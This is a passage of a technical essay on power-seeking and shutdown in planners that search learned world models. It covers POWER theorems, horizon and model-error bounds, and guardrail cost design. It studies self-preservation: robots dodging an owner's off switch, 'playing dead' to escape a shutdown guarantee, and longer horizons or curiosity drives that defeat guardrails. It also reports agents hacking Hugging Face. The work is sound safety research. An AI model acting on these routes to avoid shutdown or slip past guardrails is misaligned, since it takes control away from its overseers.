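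2γ^H·ε / (1 − γ).

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) give a smaller bound, with 1 − γ^H in the denominator. It applies to a planner that carries out all H actions before searching again, and so can make a mistake only once every H steps. The table gives the figures for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| H | Largest loss in one decision | Total, searching at every step | Total, carrying out all H actions |
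|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 198 | 198 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 190 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 73 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 1.3 | 0.013 |

If scores lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound of 190 at H = 5 is useless. The bound falls below 100 only when H is at least 69. Without a value function, ε can be as large as 100, and the planner needs H to be at least 528 to get the bound under 100. For this reason, Chang (2022), in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, calls the choice of terminal values a critical issue, even though the error shrinks exponentially with H.

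The higher total for searching at every step can actually occur. Suppose H = 5 and a machine in a corridor can either leave with no penalty or take a penalty of just under 1.90 to move one step further, where it can again leave with no penalty. Errors in V̂ can make taking the penalty once and then leaving look slightly better than leaving now. The machine keeps re-planning and taking the penalty, and loses about 190 in total. Each plan includes only one more penalty, as with the agent that kept moving right.

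Actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an engine-replacement problem with two states and γ = 0.9. A one-step planner uses the value of a policy that chooses at random, with ε = 4.0. The bound is 72.1 and the actual loss is 2.3, which is 3% of the bound but more than half of the 4.3 that an optimal policy would earn from the worse state. After two rounds of re-estimating the value and planning again, the policy is optimal.

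For shutdown, the loss in a single decision is more informative than the total loss. The planner takes an action if it is better than every alternative by more than 2γ^H·ε. In the cleaning robot example, with γ = 0.99, assigning the scores 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 in any order gives 20 objectives. For 18 of them, leaving the Dock and switching off differ in value by at least 48, because the choice is permanent. With H = 5, an error of up to about 25 in V̂, a quarter of the full scale, cannot change any of these 18 decisions, so the planner still leaves the Dock for most objectives. The other two objectives are the ones that tie on average reward, and there a small error can change the choice. Errors in V̂ therefore matter least for large, irreversible choices, which the theorems are mostly about.

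This supports the prediction only if the error is small in every state, including Off. A network never trained on states where the machine is switched off could assign Off almost any value.

### Planners with learned values

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), a planner for simulated robots, has this gap in its training. Hansen, Su and Wang argue that a planner without a terminal value is unlikely to solve the long-run problem, so they train a value function together with the world model. Their planner looks only three steps ahead. With a constant reward and γ = 0.99, which they use for one large group of tasks, those three steps contribute 3% of a plan's score and the value function contributes 97%. But their tasks have a fixed length and no condition that ends an episode early. Nothing the robot does in training can get it switched off, so the value function is never trained on the reward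 lost when that happens.

The design works well otherwise. It outperformed earlier methods across 104 tasks with the same settings. A version with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks at once, with a combined score of 71 out of 100, compared with 16 for a model with 1 million parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control of the mid-2020s. *HaM-World* (2026) also scores plans by predicted rewards and a terminal value, and improves the average result on six tasks by 10.3% with a more stable world model. Such planners are harder to redirect than one that takes a goal photograph, because the value function has to learn each new objective. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten new tasks for 20,000 steps each, and it did about twice as well as one trained from scratch.

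Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, keep the goal image and build the value function into the latent space. They give the agent a penalty of 1 for every step it is not at the goal, and train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the discounted total of these penalties. The planner still minimizes distance to the goal, but that distance now roughly measures how long the goal takes to reach. They tested this in a room divided by a wall with a door, using small and large movements, and in random mazes.

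| Latent space | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard JEPA training | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Learned value, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Learned value, one-way distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The one-way version uses a quasi-distance, which can differ between the trip from A to B and the trip back. In the maze, it beat standard training by about 7 of 80 trials, which could be chance. The wall results are more solid because they come from 200 trials each. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that the learned values are inaccurate for distant goals. One reason is discounting. At γ = 0.99, the values of goals 10 and 11 steps away differ by 0.90, but those of goals 300 and 301 steps away differ by only 0.05, which is easily lost in the network's errors. The learned values therefore guide the planner least well toward distant goals, where its horizon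 had limited it.

The one-way distance also matters for shutdown, although Destrade and colleagues do not discuss this. A robot can reach Off in one step but can never return. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so if Off is one step from the robot's present state, Off can be at most one step further from the goal than the robot is now. The planner would treat switching off as a detour of one step, when in fact the robot would never reach the goal. If the encoder instead places Off far from everything, it is wrong about how easily the robot gets there. A quasi-distance can represent Off as easy to reach and impossible to leave, but only if the training data contain irreversible moves, and the wall and the mazes contain none.

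Banerjee and colleagues tested the effect of the planning horizon in a system where a learned policy controls a simulated robot. A planner takes over when the policy's next action would lead to a state from which a backup routine, such as braking, could not keep the robot safe. The planner looks five steps ahead and adds the policy's learned value for the final state. In one illustration, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the horizon, but the right-hand one leads to a puddle further on. The planner goes left because the value function accounts for the puddle.

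They compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 on their hardest task, in which the robot has to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. H = 1 did much worse than H = 5. H = 9 learned faster than H = 5 but reached the same final performance. With H = 5, the robot earned an average return of 13.0 and needed the planner 24 times per episode. An otherwise similar system that simply used the backup routine earned −0.9 and needed it 240 times. At least in this task and with an exact model, a trained value function could replace the search beyond a few steps, but not the whole search.

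The planner in this system must also keep every simulated state within reach of the backup routine, however highly the value function rates a plan that doesn't. A similar rule could require that a person can still stop the robot, so that a far-sighted value function alone would not lead the planner to give up that option. The rule covers only what the model simulates within the horizon, so it depends on how well the model predicts whether a stop would still work.

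## When the planner searches a learned model instead of the real environment

A planner ranks plans only by the futures its model predicts, even when those predictions are wrong. Its choice of plan therefore depends on the MDP inside the model, which consists of latent states and predicted transitions, while the real MDP determines where the robot ends up when it follows that plan.

The theorems apply to the planner's choice only if their symmetry conditions hold inside the learned model. At the fork with two rooms on the left and eight on the right, the ratio of four to one came from counting the rooms the planner can predict. If the model contains only one of the eight rooms on the right, the other seven don't affect the planner's choice.

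Getting from the chosen plan to the real outcome also requires that the model predict the chosen plan correctly. A wide search makes this less likely. Suppose a model is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, but each error makes a useless plan look perfect. A planner that draws 4,096 plans, as RoboJEPA does in every round, then has a 98% chance of drawing at least one of them. (This calculation is not from the literature, and neither are the examples with rooms and switches below.)

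### What fixes the states

Counting outcomes requires deciding what counts as a distinct outcome, and critics of the theorems objected early on that this decision is arbitrary. If moving down leads to one permanent state and moving right leads to three, most objectives favor moving right. But if the state below is described as a million states that look alike, most objectives favor moving down.

Turner once shared this view but rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*. An agent's developers choose how to encode its observations and actions, for instance as camera images and motor commands. Once they have fixed these encodings, the environment determines which observation follows each action. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really 5 googolplex states is therefore a claim about an encoding, and anyone can check that it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies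 would tend to die immediately.

This leaves the choice of encoding open. A designer could give Pac-Man just three states (the start, death and lasting survival), and then survival would not lead to more outcomes than death. Turner answers that being uncertain about an agent's encoding doesn't justify assuming whatever encoding we like. That is convincing for a finished system but helps less with systems nobody has designed yet. Performance still narrows the possibilities, since an agent that can tell only three situations apart would play badly.

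Another objection is that if the state includes a log of every past action, such as a blog that nobody reads, no two histories lead to the same state, and every state has the same POWER. Suppose the cleaning robot with 1,024 possible plans has such a log. If the log continues after the robot is off, each of the four first actions leads to 256 final states, so switching off is best for one random objective in four, like any other first action. If the robot's own computer writes the log, switching off ends it. Shutdown then leads to one final state and the other three actions lead to 768, so shutdown is best for one random objective in 769. Whether the log survives a shutdown is a physical fact about the robot, which supports Turner. But both figures count objectives that depend on the log's contents, and few people would write such an objective.

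Turner's argument has to change for planners that search a learned model, because their transitions come from a trained network. The encodings, the training data and the training run together determine the MDP that such a planner searches. The count is easier to check in this MDP, because researchers can give the model a large sample of plans and record where it predicts each one will end, without moving a robot.

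### Recordings without a shutdown

Suppose none of the training recordings shows what the off switch does. The network still returns a prediction for a plan that presses it, most likely that the arm moves and work continues, as happened after similar movements in the recordings. Since no plan is predicted to end in shutdown, the score assigned to shutdown doesn't affect the planner's choice, however the scores are permuted.

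For example, two routes to a cup may have the same predicted score, although the arm brushes the switch on one of them. The planner takes each route half the time, so it turns the robot off half the time without seeking or avoiding shutdown, whatever value the objective assigns to being off. It also has no reason to stop a person who is walking toward the switch, because the model predicts that the robot will keep working after the person arrives. The robot might still block the doorway if the shortest path happened to lead there.

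Re-planning from a new camera picture cannot correct this error, because the robot takes no more pictures once it is off. Someone else has to record the event and add it to the training data.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested how a planner behaves where training data are thin. They divided the workspace of Push-T, a block-pushing task, by how often the training data showed the block in each part. The planner succeeded in all 39 trials from the best-covered starting positions and in 80% of the 40 trials from the worst-covered ones. One-step predictions of the block's position were also worse in the thinly covered regions. Reweighting the training data to raise those regions' share of examples from 27% to 44% did not detectably improve planning there. Shutdown is a more extreme case, since reweighting cannot help if the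 data contain no examples of it.

This indifference may not last. Models trained on a wider range of video will learn from footage of machines being switched off. *General agents need world models* also gives a theoretical reason. If an agent performs close enough to optimally on many simple goals, an algorithm can recover an approximate model of the environment from its policy, and the approximation improves as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. A robot that keeps hitting its own switch on the way to the cup performs badly, so a robot that reliably reaches its goals has to treat the two routes differently. Its model then contains Off as an outcome, and the count of objectives applies to it again.

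### Rooms behind a wall

A model can also contain options that do not exist. Suppose a building has two rooms on the left and two on the right, but the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a wall on the right to reach six more. With random scores and a long enough horizon, the chance that the best predicted room is on the right rises from 1/2 to 4/5. At least four times as many objectives favor the right as favor the left in the model, although there is no such tendency in the real building.

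The room the model predicts to be best does not exist for six in ten objectives. In those cases, the robot drives up to the wall and stops. Re-planning does not free it, because the model still predicts an open path and the planner picks the same plan every cycle. If the model wrongly predicted spare batteries in a cabinet, the robot would make a similarly futile trip, which might look to an observer like an attempt to gather resources.

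There is some evidence of how well trained models represent walls in TwoRoom, a simulated space where a small agent has to use a door to get from one room to the other. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the model of Maes and colleagues for this task. At the same physical distance, the encoder placed two positions in different rooms 1.79 times as far apart as two positions in the same room, so its latent space reflects the wall. This result covers only one encoder, and it doesn't show whether the predictor ever lets the agent pass through the wall.

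Singh's planning results show why one should check each model separately. On 110 pairs of goals matched for distance, the planner using one trained model reached 79% of the goals in the same room and 40% of those across the wall. After Singh corrected how actions were passed to that model, the planner reached 75% and 62%. With a model from a corrected training run, the planner reached 15% and 21%. The apparent effect of the wall was highly significant in the first test but absent in the last.

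Options that exist only in the learned model should be easier to correct than real options the model lacks. If the model contains a room that doesn't exist, a planner that heads for it will soon be recorded stuck at a wall, and developers can train the model on that recording. But the planner has no reason to try an option its model lacks.

### Different outcomes with the same latent state

An encoder can give different situations the same latent state. Suppose the eight rooms on the right of the fork look alike to the camera and share one latent state, while the two on the left have one each. The model then contains three final states, and the best one is on the right for one objective in three instead of four in five. Merging outcomes can therefore reverse a tendency, as a short horizon can. An encoder that is too sensitive can instead split one outcome into many. If it gives a switched-off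 robot a different latent state for every change in the light, it recreates Thorstad's Dreamland inside the model.

Merging affects shutdown most directly when Off shares a latent state with something else. For example, a camera may take the same picture of a robot whether it is waiting at its Dock or switched off there. Any objective that scores the latent state then gives both the same score, so a planner whose goal is to be at the Dock has no reason to avoid the switch.

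A single observation can leave out information that matters a great deal. *HaM-World* reports that removing its model's memory of past observations and actions cut the return from 184 to 59 on a simulated running task and from 254 to 34 on a finger-spinning task.

States can also merge during the simulation. *HaM-World* explains that if every step pulls predicted states slightly closer together, different states eventually become one, and the networks that estimate reward and value can no longer distinguish the plans. If each step shrank the differences by 5%, for example, 74% of a difference would remain after 6 steps, 49% after 14 and 8% after 50. So although a longer horizon makes more real outcomes reachable, the model distinguishes them less well.

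Better encoders should separate more outcomes, but an encoder that uses more latent dimensions may still fail to separate the outcomes that matter. The encoder from Singh's corrected training run spread its latent states over about 68 of 192 dimensions, compared with 19 for the earlier encoder. Simple networks could predict the agent's position and movement about equally well from either encoder's latent states, and Singh does not know what the extra dimensions represent.

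### POWER relative to what an agent knows

The standard definition of POWER assumes optimal play, so it includes options that an agent has no realistic way to find. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues use this example in an appendix, where they define POWER for suboptimal agents.

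The formal example has a start state and an astronomically large number of actions. Half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error soon finds the first, second and fifth final states, but will practically never find the third or fourth.

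The revised definition replaces the optimal policy with a function that takes an objective and returns the best policy the agent knows for that objective. Turner and colleagues compare three such functions. The figures here are for uniform random scores and a far-sighted agent.

| What the agent knows | How it ends up | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | An average final state | 1/2 |
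| Everything except the two rare actions | The best of 3 final states | 3/4 |
| Everything | The best of 5 final states | 5/6 |

Knowledge also changes which direction leads to more POWER. The agent that hasn't found the rare actions knows of two final states on the left and one on the right, so the left has more POWER (2/3 versus 1/2). With full knowledge, the right has more (3/4 versus 2/3).

A receding-horizon planner also maps objectives to behavior, so the definition of POWER applies to it. Its POWER is the average score it actually achieves, not the score it predicts, and researchers could estimate this by running the planner on many goals from the same starting point.

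In the building with the imaginary rooms, suppose a robot stuck at the wall scores 0. The planner heads for the best of ten predicted rooms. That room's score averages 10/11, but the room exists for only four objectives in ten, so the robot's POWER is 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.36. With a correct map, it would be 0.8. Entering a real room at random would give 0.5, so this robot would do better without planning.

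Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with limited knowledge can gain power by learning as well as by moving to better states. The planners described here do not score a plan higher for teaching the robot something useful, because the learned models do not simulate their own later training.

### Whether an agent still accepts shutdown after a small change

Suppose tests show that a robot reliably lets people switch it off. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether it will still do so if its environment changes slightly. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave, and they count an agent as accepting shutdown if it ends up in one of those states.

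The first theorem supposes that every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state closely resembles a safe one. Two states are similar if each action gives them similar rewards and leads to similar next states, where the similarity of the next states is measured in the same way.

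Without the proviso, the theorem is false. Gunter and colleagues construct a counterexample in which every transition to shutdown leads instead to a nearly identical state that the agent can escape with a small probability at each step. The change to the MDP can be arbitrarily small, but near-optimal policies in the new MDP never shut down. With an escape probability of 0.001, the agent would lie still for about 1,000 steps and then resume. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", after similar behavior that researchers observed in evolving digital organisms.

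Gunter and colleagues do not apply the theorem to planners with learned models. For such a planner, the relevant MDP is the one in its model, because if its plans are near-optimal anywhere, they are near-optimal there. Retraining the world model therefore counts as a change of environment, even if nothing in the building has moved. The proviso is hard to meet if the encoder places a waiting robot close to one that is off, so in this respect an encoder that clearly separates the two makes the guarantee easier to obtain.

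The second theorem limits how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the environment changes, for a fixed policy that responds smoothly to its input, such as a language model. For small enough changes and a single safe state, the probability falls by less than n(n + 1) times the size of the change, where n is roughly the number of steps the agent takes to shut down. If n is 10, a change of size 0.0001 can reduce the probability by about one percentage point. If n is 100, the same change could reduce it from certainty to zero. The size of a change is a sum over all states, actions and next states, so a realistic change would usually be far larger than 0.0001.

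This theorem fits MPPI better than it fits a planner that picks the best of several plans. Picking the best plan is not smooth, because a slight change in a predicted cost can make the planner switch to a completely different plan. MPPI's exponential weights change gradually, which is closer to what the theorem requires.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accepting shutdown is narrow. Under it, a robot counts as safe if it has a small chance of switching off at each step, or if it resists for a while and then gives in. They also expect their limits to weaken as language models become more capable, because better models represent tests and real use less similarly.

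Changes that look small to a person can be large for a model. To save money, Singh first tested planners in a 32-pixel imitation of TwoRoom, with the same two rooms and wall but a slightly different border and door. In latent space, its images were about 25 times as far from the training data as neighboring training images were from each other, and planners using three different trained models did worse than random actions. A standard check of the encoder on images like those in the training data showed no problem.

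### Why planners look only a few steps ahead

A planner with a perfect model would have little reason to stop simulating after five steps, apart from the computing cost. Nan Jiang and colleagues analyzed the effect of an imperfect model in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). Their planner estimates the transition probabilities from a limited number of samples and plans with a discount rate γ that may be lower than the rate γ* by which people judge the result. For scores between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best policy is, with high probability, at most

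1/(1−γ*) − 1/(1−γ) + 2c/(1−γ)²

c measures the uncertainty in the estimated model and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The first two terms are the loss from planning with too short a horizon, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ*. The last term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

If γ* is 0.99 and c is 0.01, planning with the full γ* gives a limit of 200 on the loss, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. The limit is lowest, at 87.5, when the effective horizon is 25 steps. Halving c takes four times as much data and doubles the best horizon to 50. These figures treat c as fixed, although it rises somewhat with γ because more policies could be optimal. The theorem is about discount rates, but cutting off the search at a fixed depth helps for a similar reason, because it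 limits how many predictions build on one another.

A short horizon can therefore be the best response to a poor model, but developers have a reason to lengthen it once their models are good enough. So the protection described earlier, that a planner with H = 5 won't spend 20 steps connecting a second power supply, may last only as long as the model is poor. Developers can also make a planner look further ahead without more predictions by training models whose predictions each cover more time.

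### Measurements from 2026

*HaM-World* reports a limit of this kind. Extending its planner's horizon from the usual 6 steps to 14 lowered the return on three of four simulated control tasks and made planning take 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The model's prediction errors also grew faster than TD-MPC2's. They were lower than TD-MPC2's on all four tasks at three and five steps ahead, on two tasks at ten steps, and on none at twenty.

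The error comparison is weaker evidence than the returns because it sums errors over the whole latent vector, which has 48 numbers in *HaM-World* and 128 in TD-MPC2. As Cheung and He point out, each model's latent space also has its own scale.

In Singh's reproduction, the planner always looked 25 environment steps ahead, but the goal came from either 25 or 100 steps later in a recording. Singh tested three models, one released by Maes and colleagues and two of Singh's own. The table gives each model's one-step prediction error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

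| One-step error | Goal 25 steps ahead | Goal 100 steps ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps ahead, 150 steps allowed | Average final distance from goal (100 ahead, 50 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 41 |
| 0.41 (released model) | 84% | 12% | 14% | 123 |
| 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 117 |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111 |

Planning worked better with more accurate models when the goals were nearby, but for distant goals the least accurate model was by far the best. With 50 steps allowed, planners using the other two models reached more of the goals than an agent acting at random, but they tended to overshoot and ended up further from the goal on average. Singh suggests, but did not test, that an accurate model gives the planner a sharper cost function, which pushes it toward the largest possible movements.

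Other explanations are possible. The two overshooting models used the last three pictures as input, and the cautious one used only the latest. Singh trained the two new models only once each and tested all three on 50 episodes per setting. The distant goals were also unusual, because the only recordings long enough to supply them were ones in which the original agent had run out of time. The results are a reason not to judge a planner by its model's one-step error, but they do not show that accuracy harms planning.

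Cheung and He studied the same question with more repetitions. They trained the models released by Maes and colleagues for five more passes through the data, and measured errors in physical units by training a separate network to translate latent states into positions and angles. On Push-T, the first of these passes reduced the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The other four reduced the error by a further 11%, but success rose by only 0.2 points. Across the 15 models saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 93% and success changed by −0.7 points, well within the noise.

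This happened even though the planner still had room to improve. From the thinly covered starting positions, its success rate began at 80%, rose to 89% after the first pass, and then stayed between 86% and 88%. But 50 test episodes are too few to detect differences smaller than about four to seven points, and one unchanged model's success rate on a cube-moving task ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the random seed. Cheung and He also studied only one small model design and only one-step errors, and they name errors over longer simulations as the most promising thing to measure next.

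Both studies suggest that a falling one-step error is a poor guide to how far ahead a planner can usefully look. It is also a poor guide to when options that take many steps to reach, such as the second power supply, will start to affect the planner's choices. A more direct test would be to lengthen a given planner's horizon and record when its choices begin to change.

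## Which objectives are counted when people set the cost

A planner with a long horizon and an accurate model still pursues only the objective it has. The theorems count over every way of assigning scores to states, but in practice a person chooses the planner's cost, usually by giving it a photograph of the finished task. A count over rearranged scores applies to the planner only if someone could actually give it those scores.

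### Counting goals instead of scores

For a goal-conditioned planner, most rearrangements are not objectives anyone could give. Take a corridor of five cells in which the cost of a cell is its distance from the goal. (This example and the others with numbers in this section are not from the literature, unless a source is named.)

| Goal | Cost of cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
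| Cell 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Cell 3 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Cell 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 |
| Cell 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

The five costs in the first row can be arranged in 120 ways, but only two of those, the first row and the last, are distances to a goal. One of the other 118 gives cell 1 a cost of 0 and cell 5 a cost of 1, which makes the far end of the corridor the second-best place to be, and no goal photograph produces those costs.

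Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires the permuted objectives to stay within the set being considered. A permutation turns the distance to one goal into the distance to another only if it preserves the distance between every pair of states, as flipping the corridor end to end does. A latent space learned from video will rarely have such a symmetry, so the theorem usually gives no guarantee about distance costs.

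Counting goals instead requires no symmetry. A planner that scores only the last predicted state heads for the reachable state closest to the goal, so the robot stays on for the share of goals whose closest reachable state has it switched on. If people picked each reachable final state as the goal equally often, the results would match those for random scores. The robot at the fork would go right for eight out of ten rooms, and the cleaning robot would leave its Dock for two out of three goals.

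When people choose the goals, the share that require the robot to stay on for a while is close to 100%, well above the two thirds that the symmetric count gives. An owner who wants the robot off can press the switch, so nearly every goal photograph shows a finished task, and the robot needs power until the task is finished.

For other options, the share could be anything. In the earlier example with eight locked rooms and two open ones, the robot needs the key for 80% of its goals if the owner asks for each room equally often, and for none if the owner asks only for the open rooms. Developers could measure the share by logging the goals that users give and checking which ones the planner can reach without the key.

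Which objectives are counted will depend on what people use these planners for. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes a much wider range of uses than moving cups. A user specifies a target state, and an optimization procedure finds the interventions that lead to it. The target could be a property of a chemical compound, a patient's health or the output of an industrial process. Reaching targets like these probably requires energy, equipment and other people's cooperation more often than putting a cup on a shelf does.

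POWER averages over many objectives, but a goal-conditioned planner pursues one at a time, so nothing in its objective favors keeping options open beyond those the current goal requires. If the cup is in a room whose door locks behind the robot, the planner also sends the robot in, even though the robot will then be unable to do its next job.

### LeCun's case for safety by construction

Distance to a photograph of the goal leaves out almost everything people care about on the way there. LeCun therefore splits the cost in two. The task cost measures how far the outcome is from the goal. The guardrail costs are fixed terms that score every predicted state along the path, at every level if the planner has several. The planner minimizes the total. A plan that puts the cup in the right place but hits someone's arm would have a low task cost and a high guardrail cost. The aim is to make systems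 controllable by design rather than through fine-tuning.

LeCun defended this design in February 2026 against Yoshua Bengio. At a summit in Delhi, Bengio had proposed AI systems that make predictions without having any goal, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes LeCun's answer at length. He thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that language models are unsafe because they have none and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He says his own systems would "by construction" be able to do nothing except fulfill the goals people give them, within the guardrails.

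The two positions are closer than this suggests, because both designs check an agent's actions against a prediction. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio says that a predictor without goals could serve as a guardrail for an agent that has them. LeCun wants agents to predict more. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether the system that predicts should also act.

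LeCun is also confident about existing systems. In October 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about the year's rogue AI incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He blamed badly designed sandboxes and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He may well be right, but this supports his design less clearly than he suggests. The theorems describe agents that do exactly what they are asked to do and use any route the request leaves open. Moving the restrictions from the sandbox into the cost function helps only if the cost function leaves fewer routes open than the sandbox did.

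He has also compared the risk to that of flying, according to dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Airliners became very safe through decades of testing, certification and accident investigation, so the comparison better supports the claim that engineers can make planners safe than the claim that the architecture already makes them safe.

A planner with a guardrail cost has an advantage over a language model because it applies that cost to every plan it scores, whereas a language model's good behavior depends on how its training generalizes to a new request. Whether this protects people depends on several things, including whether the planner scores the plan it carries out. RoboJEPA carries out a mean plan that it may never score. Following that plan can make the robot hit a person even if every plan in the average satisfies the guardrail. A planner avoids this problem if it carries out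 its best single plan or checks the mean before moving.

### How large a penalty has to be

Guardrails also change the count of objectives. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner reaches for its off switch. The robot can allow this and end in Off, or dodge and drive to the Kitchen or the Study. As in the Pac-Man table, the three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible task objectives. The guardrail adds a fixed term to the scores for the Kitchen and the Study.

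| Fixed term on dodging | Task objectives for which the robot dodges, out of six |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| −6 | 2 |
| −12 | 0 |

With a penalty of 6, a room that scores 10 is worth only 4, less than an Off that scores 5, so the robot dodges only if Off scores 0. With a penalty of 12, the best room is worth −2, so Off is always worth more. The robot's tendency to dodge changes when the penalty reaches 5, the gap between neighboring scores, and disappears at 10, the gap between the best score and the worst. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on how far apart the task's scores are.

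This doesn't contradict the theorem. The guardrail stays attached to dodging when the task scores are rearranged, so rearranging the total scores would produce objectives that the designers have ruled out. With a penalty of 6, the theorem applies in the opposite direction. Swapping Off's task score with the Kitchen's turns both objectives that favor dodging into objectives that favor Off. Swapping it with the Study's turns them into two more objectives that favor Off, so at least twice as many objectives favor Off as favor dodging.

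The penalty in this example applies only when the owner reaches for the switch. If it applied whenever the robot stayed on, a penalty of 12 would make the robot switch itself off every morning. The guardrail therefore has to detect a request to stop, which is much harder to express as a cost than the presence of an obstacle.

Interfering with a switch usually succeeds only some of the time. The philosopher Elliott Thornley models this with an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press it itself. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), his result is that under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button. One condition is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the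 button. A guardrail on interference is one way to make that condition false.

The model also shows how large the guardrail has to be. Let g be the chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone, and f the lower chance if it interferes. Let U be the value of continuing and P the value of being shut down. Interfering then gains

(g − f) × (U − P)

and the penalty has to be larger than this. With g = 0.5, f = 0.1, U = 10 and P = 5, the threshold is 2. A better method of interference lowers f and raises the threshold, up to 5 if the agent can interfere reliably from a starting chance of 1. So a penalty that is large enough for a clumsy robot may be too small for a skillful one.

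Whether a guardrail works also depends on the planning horizon. Suppose the robot adds up its scores, getting 10 per step in the Kitchen and 5 per step in Off. Dodging gains 5 per step, and the guardrail subtracts 12 once, when the robot dodges. At H = 2 the gain is 10, less than the penalty, so the robot lets the owner press the switch. At H = 3 the gain is 15, so it dodges. With γ = 0.99 and an accurate terminal value function, the gain approaches 500. Developers who lengthen a planner's horizon or add a terminal value function can therefore defeat a guardrail that worked before, without changing the guardrail itself.

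Penalizing every step where the robot acts against the owner's request solves this, because the penalty then grows as fast as the gain. LeCun's rule that guardrails apply to the whole trajectory does this if the guardrail can detect from a later state that the robot is disobeying. An image of the robot sweeping the kitchen an hour later may not show that.

In his February statement, LeCun called the guardrails constraints that the system must obey, which would mean discarding every plan that breaks one, however valuable the task. Designers would then not have to decide how large a penalty to set, but the planner would need a safe default for cases where every sampled plan breaks a guardrail. A constraint also needs a fixed threshold, so one set at ten centimeters does nothing to discourage the arm from passing eleven centimeters from a person, whereas a penalty that rises as the arm gets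 closer discourages near misses.

### Built-in costs that favor staying on

LeCun's 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence proposes a set of unchangeable "intrinsic" costs and names hunger, pain and curiosity as likely ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on systems that plan with a learned model, argues that all three work against human control, because they give a system reason to gather resources, avoid interference and stay on, whatever its task.

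In the example with six objectives, a curiosity term would favor both rooms over Off, because a robot that is off learns nothing. If the term adds 6 to each room's value, the robot dodges the owner under all six objectives instead of four, since even the second-best room is then worth 11. A guardrail of −6 would only cancel the curiosity term and bring the count back to four.

Hunger, in the form of a cost on low energy, would weaken the protection that a short horizon gives, because it can reward each step toward a second power supply individually. People have hunger for much the same reason, since it makes them look for food long before they could starve.

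Byrnes doubts that LeCun could solve the problem by dropping the three drives, because curiosity may be essential for the system to learn at all, and ordinary goals cause the same trouble. For example, a system whose goal is to design a better solar cell also does better if it has resources and nobody switches it off. Byrnes also thinks it is not enough for a system to treat people well in return for good treatment, since a person without any kindness may also cooperate for as long as it benefits them.

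The same 2022 paper only briefly mentions costs that would make a system care about people, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his reconstruction, people watch video of the robot and rate how well the humans in it are doing. The developers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and use it as a cost. Byrnes's worst case is a system that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. The network might give this a high rating because the rated video included nothing like it.

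The frozen network can be wrong about a new kind of situation, and the learned critic, which estimates future costs, can be wrong about a new kind of plan. A wide search makes both errors more likely to matter, as it does with errors in the world model. Byrnes sees some promise in a penalty that keeps the system close to familiar situations, but expects the obvious versions to stop it from learning or inventing anything.

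A reader of the critique pointed out that LeCun's built-in costs take latent states as input, which led Byrnes to ask what happens if the encoder keeps learning. The same situation may later have a different latent state, so the meaning of the input would change while the cost stayed fixed. RoboJEPA would avoid this because its encoder is fixed, but LeWorldModel trains its encoder together with the predictor, so a guardrail built on one version would need checking after each retraining.

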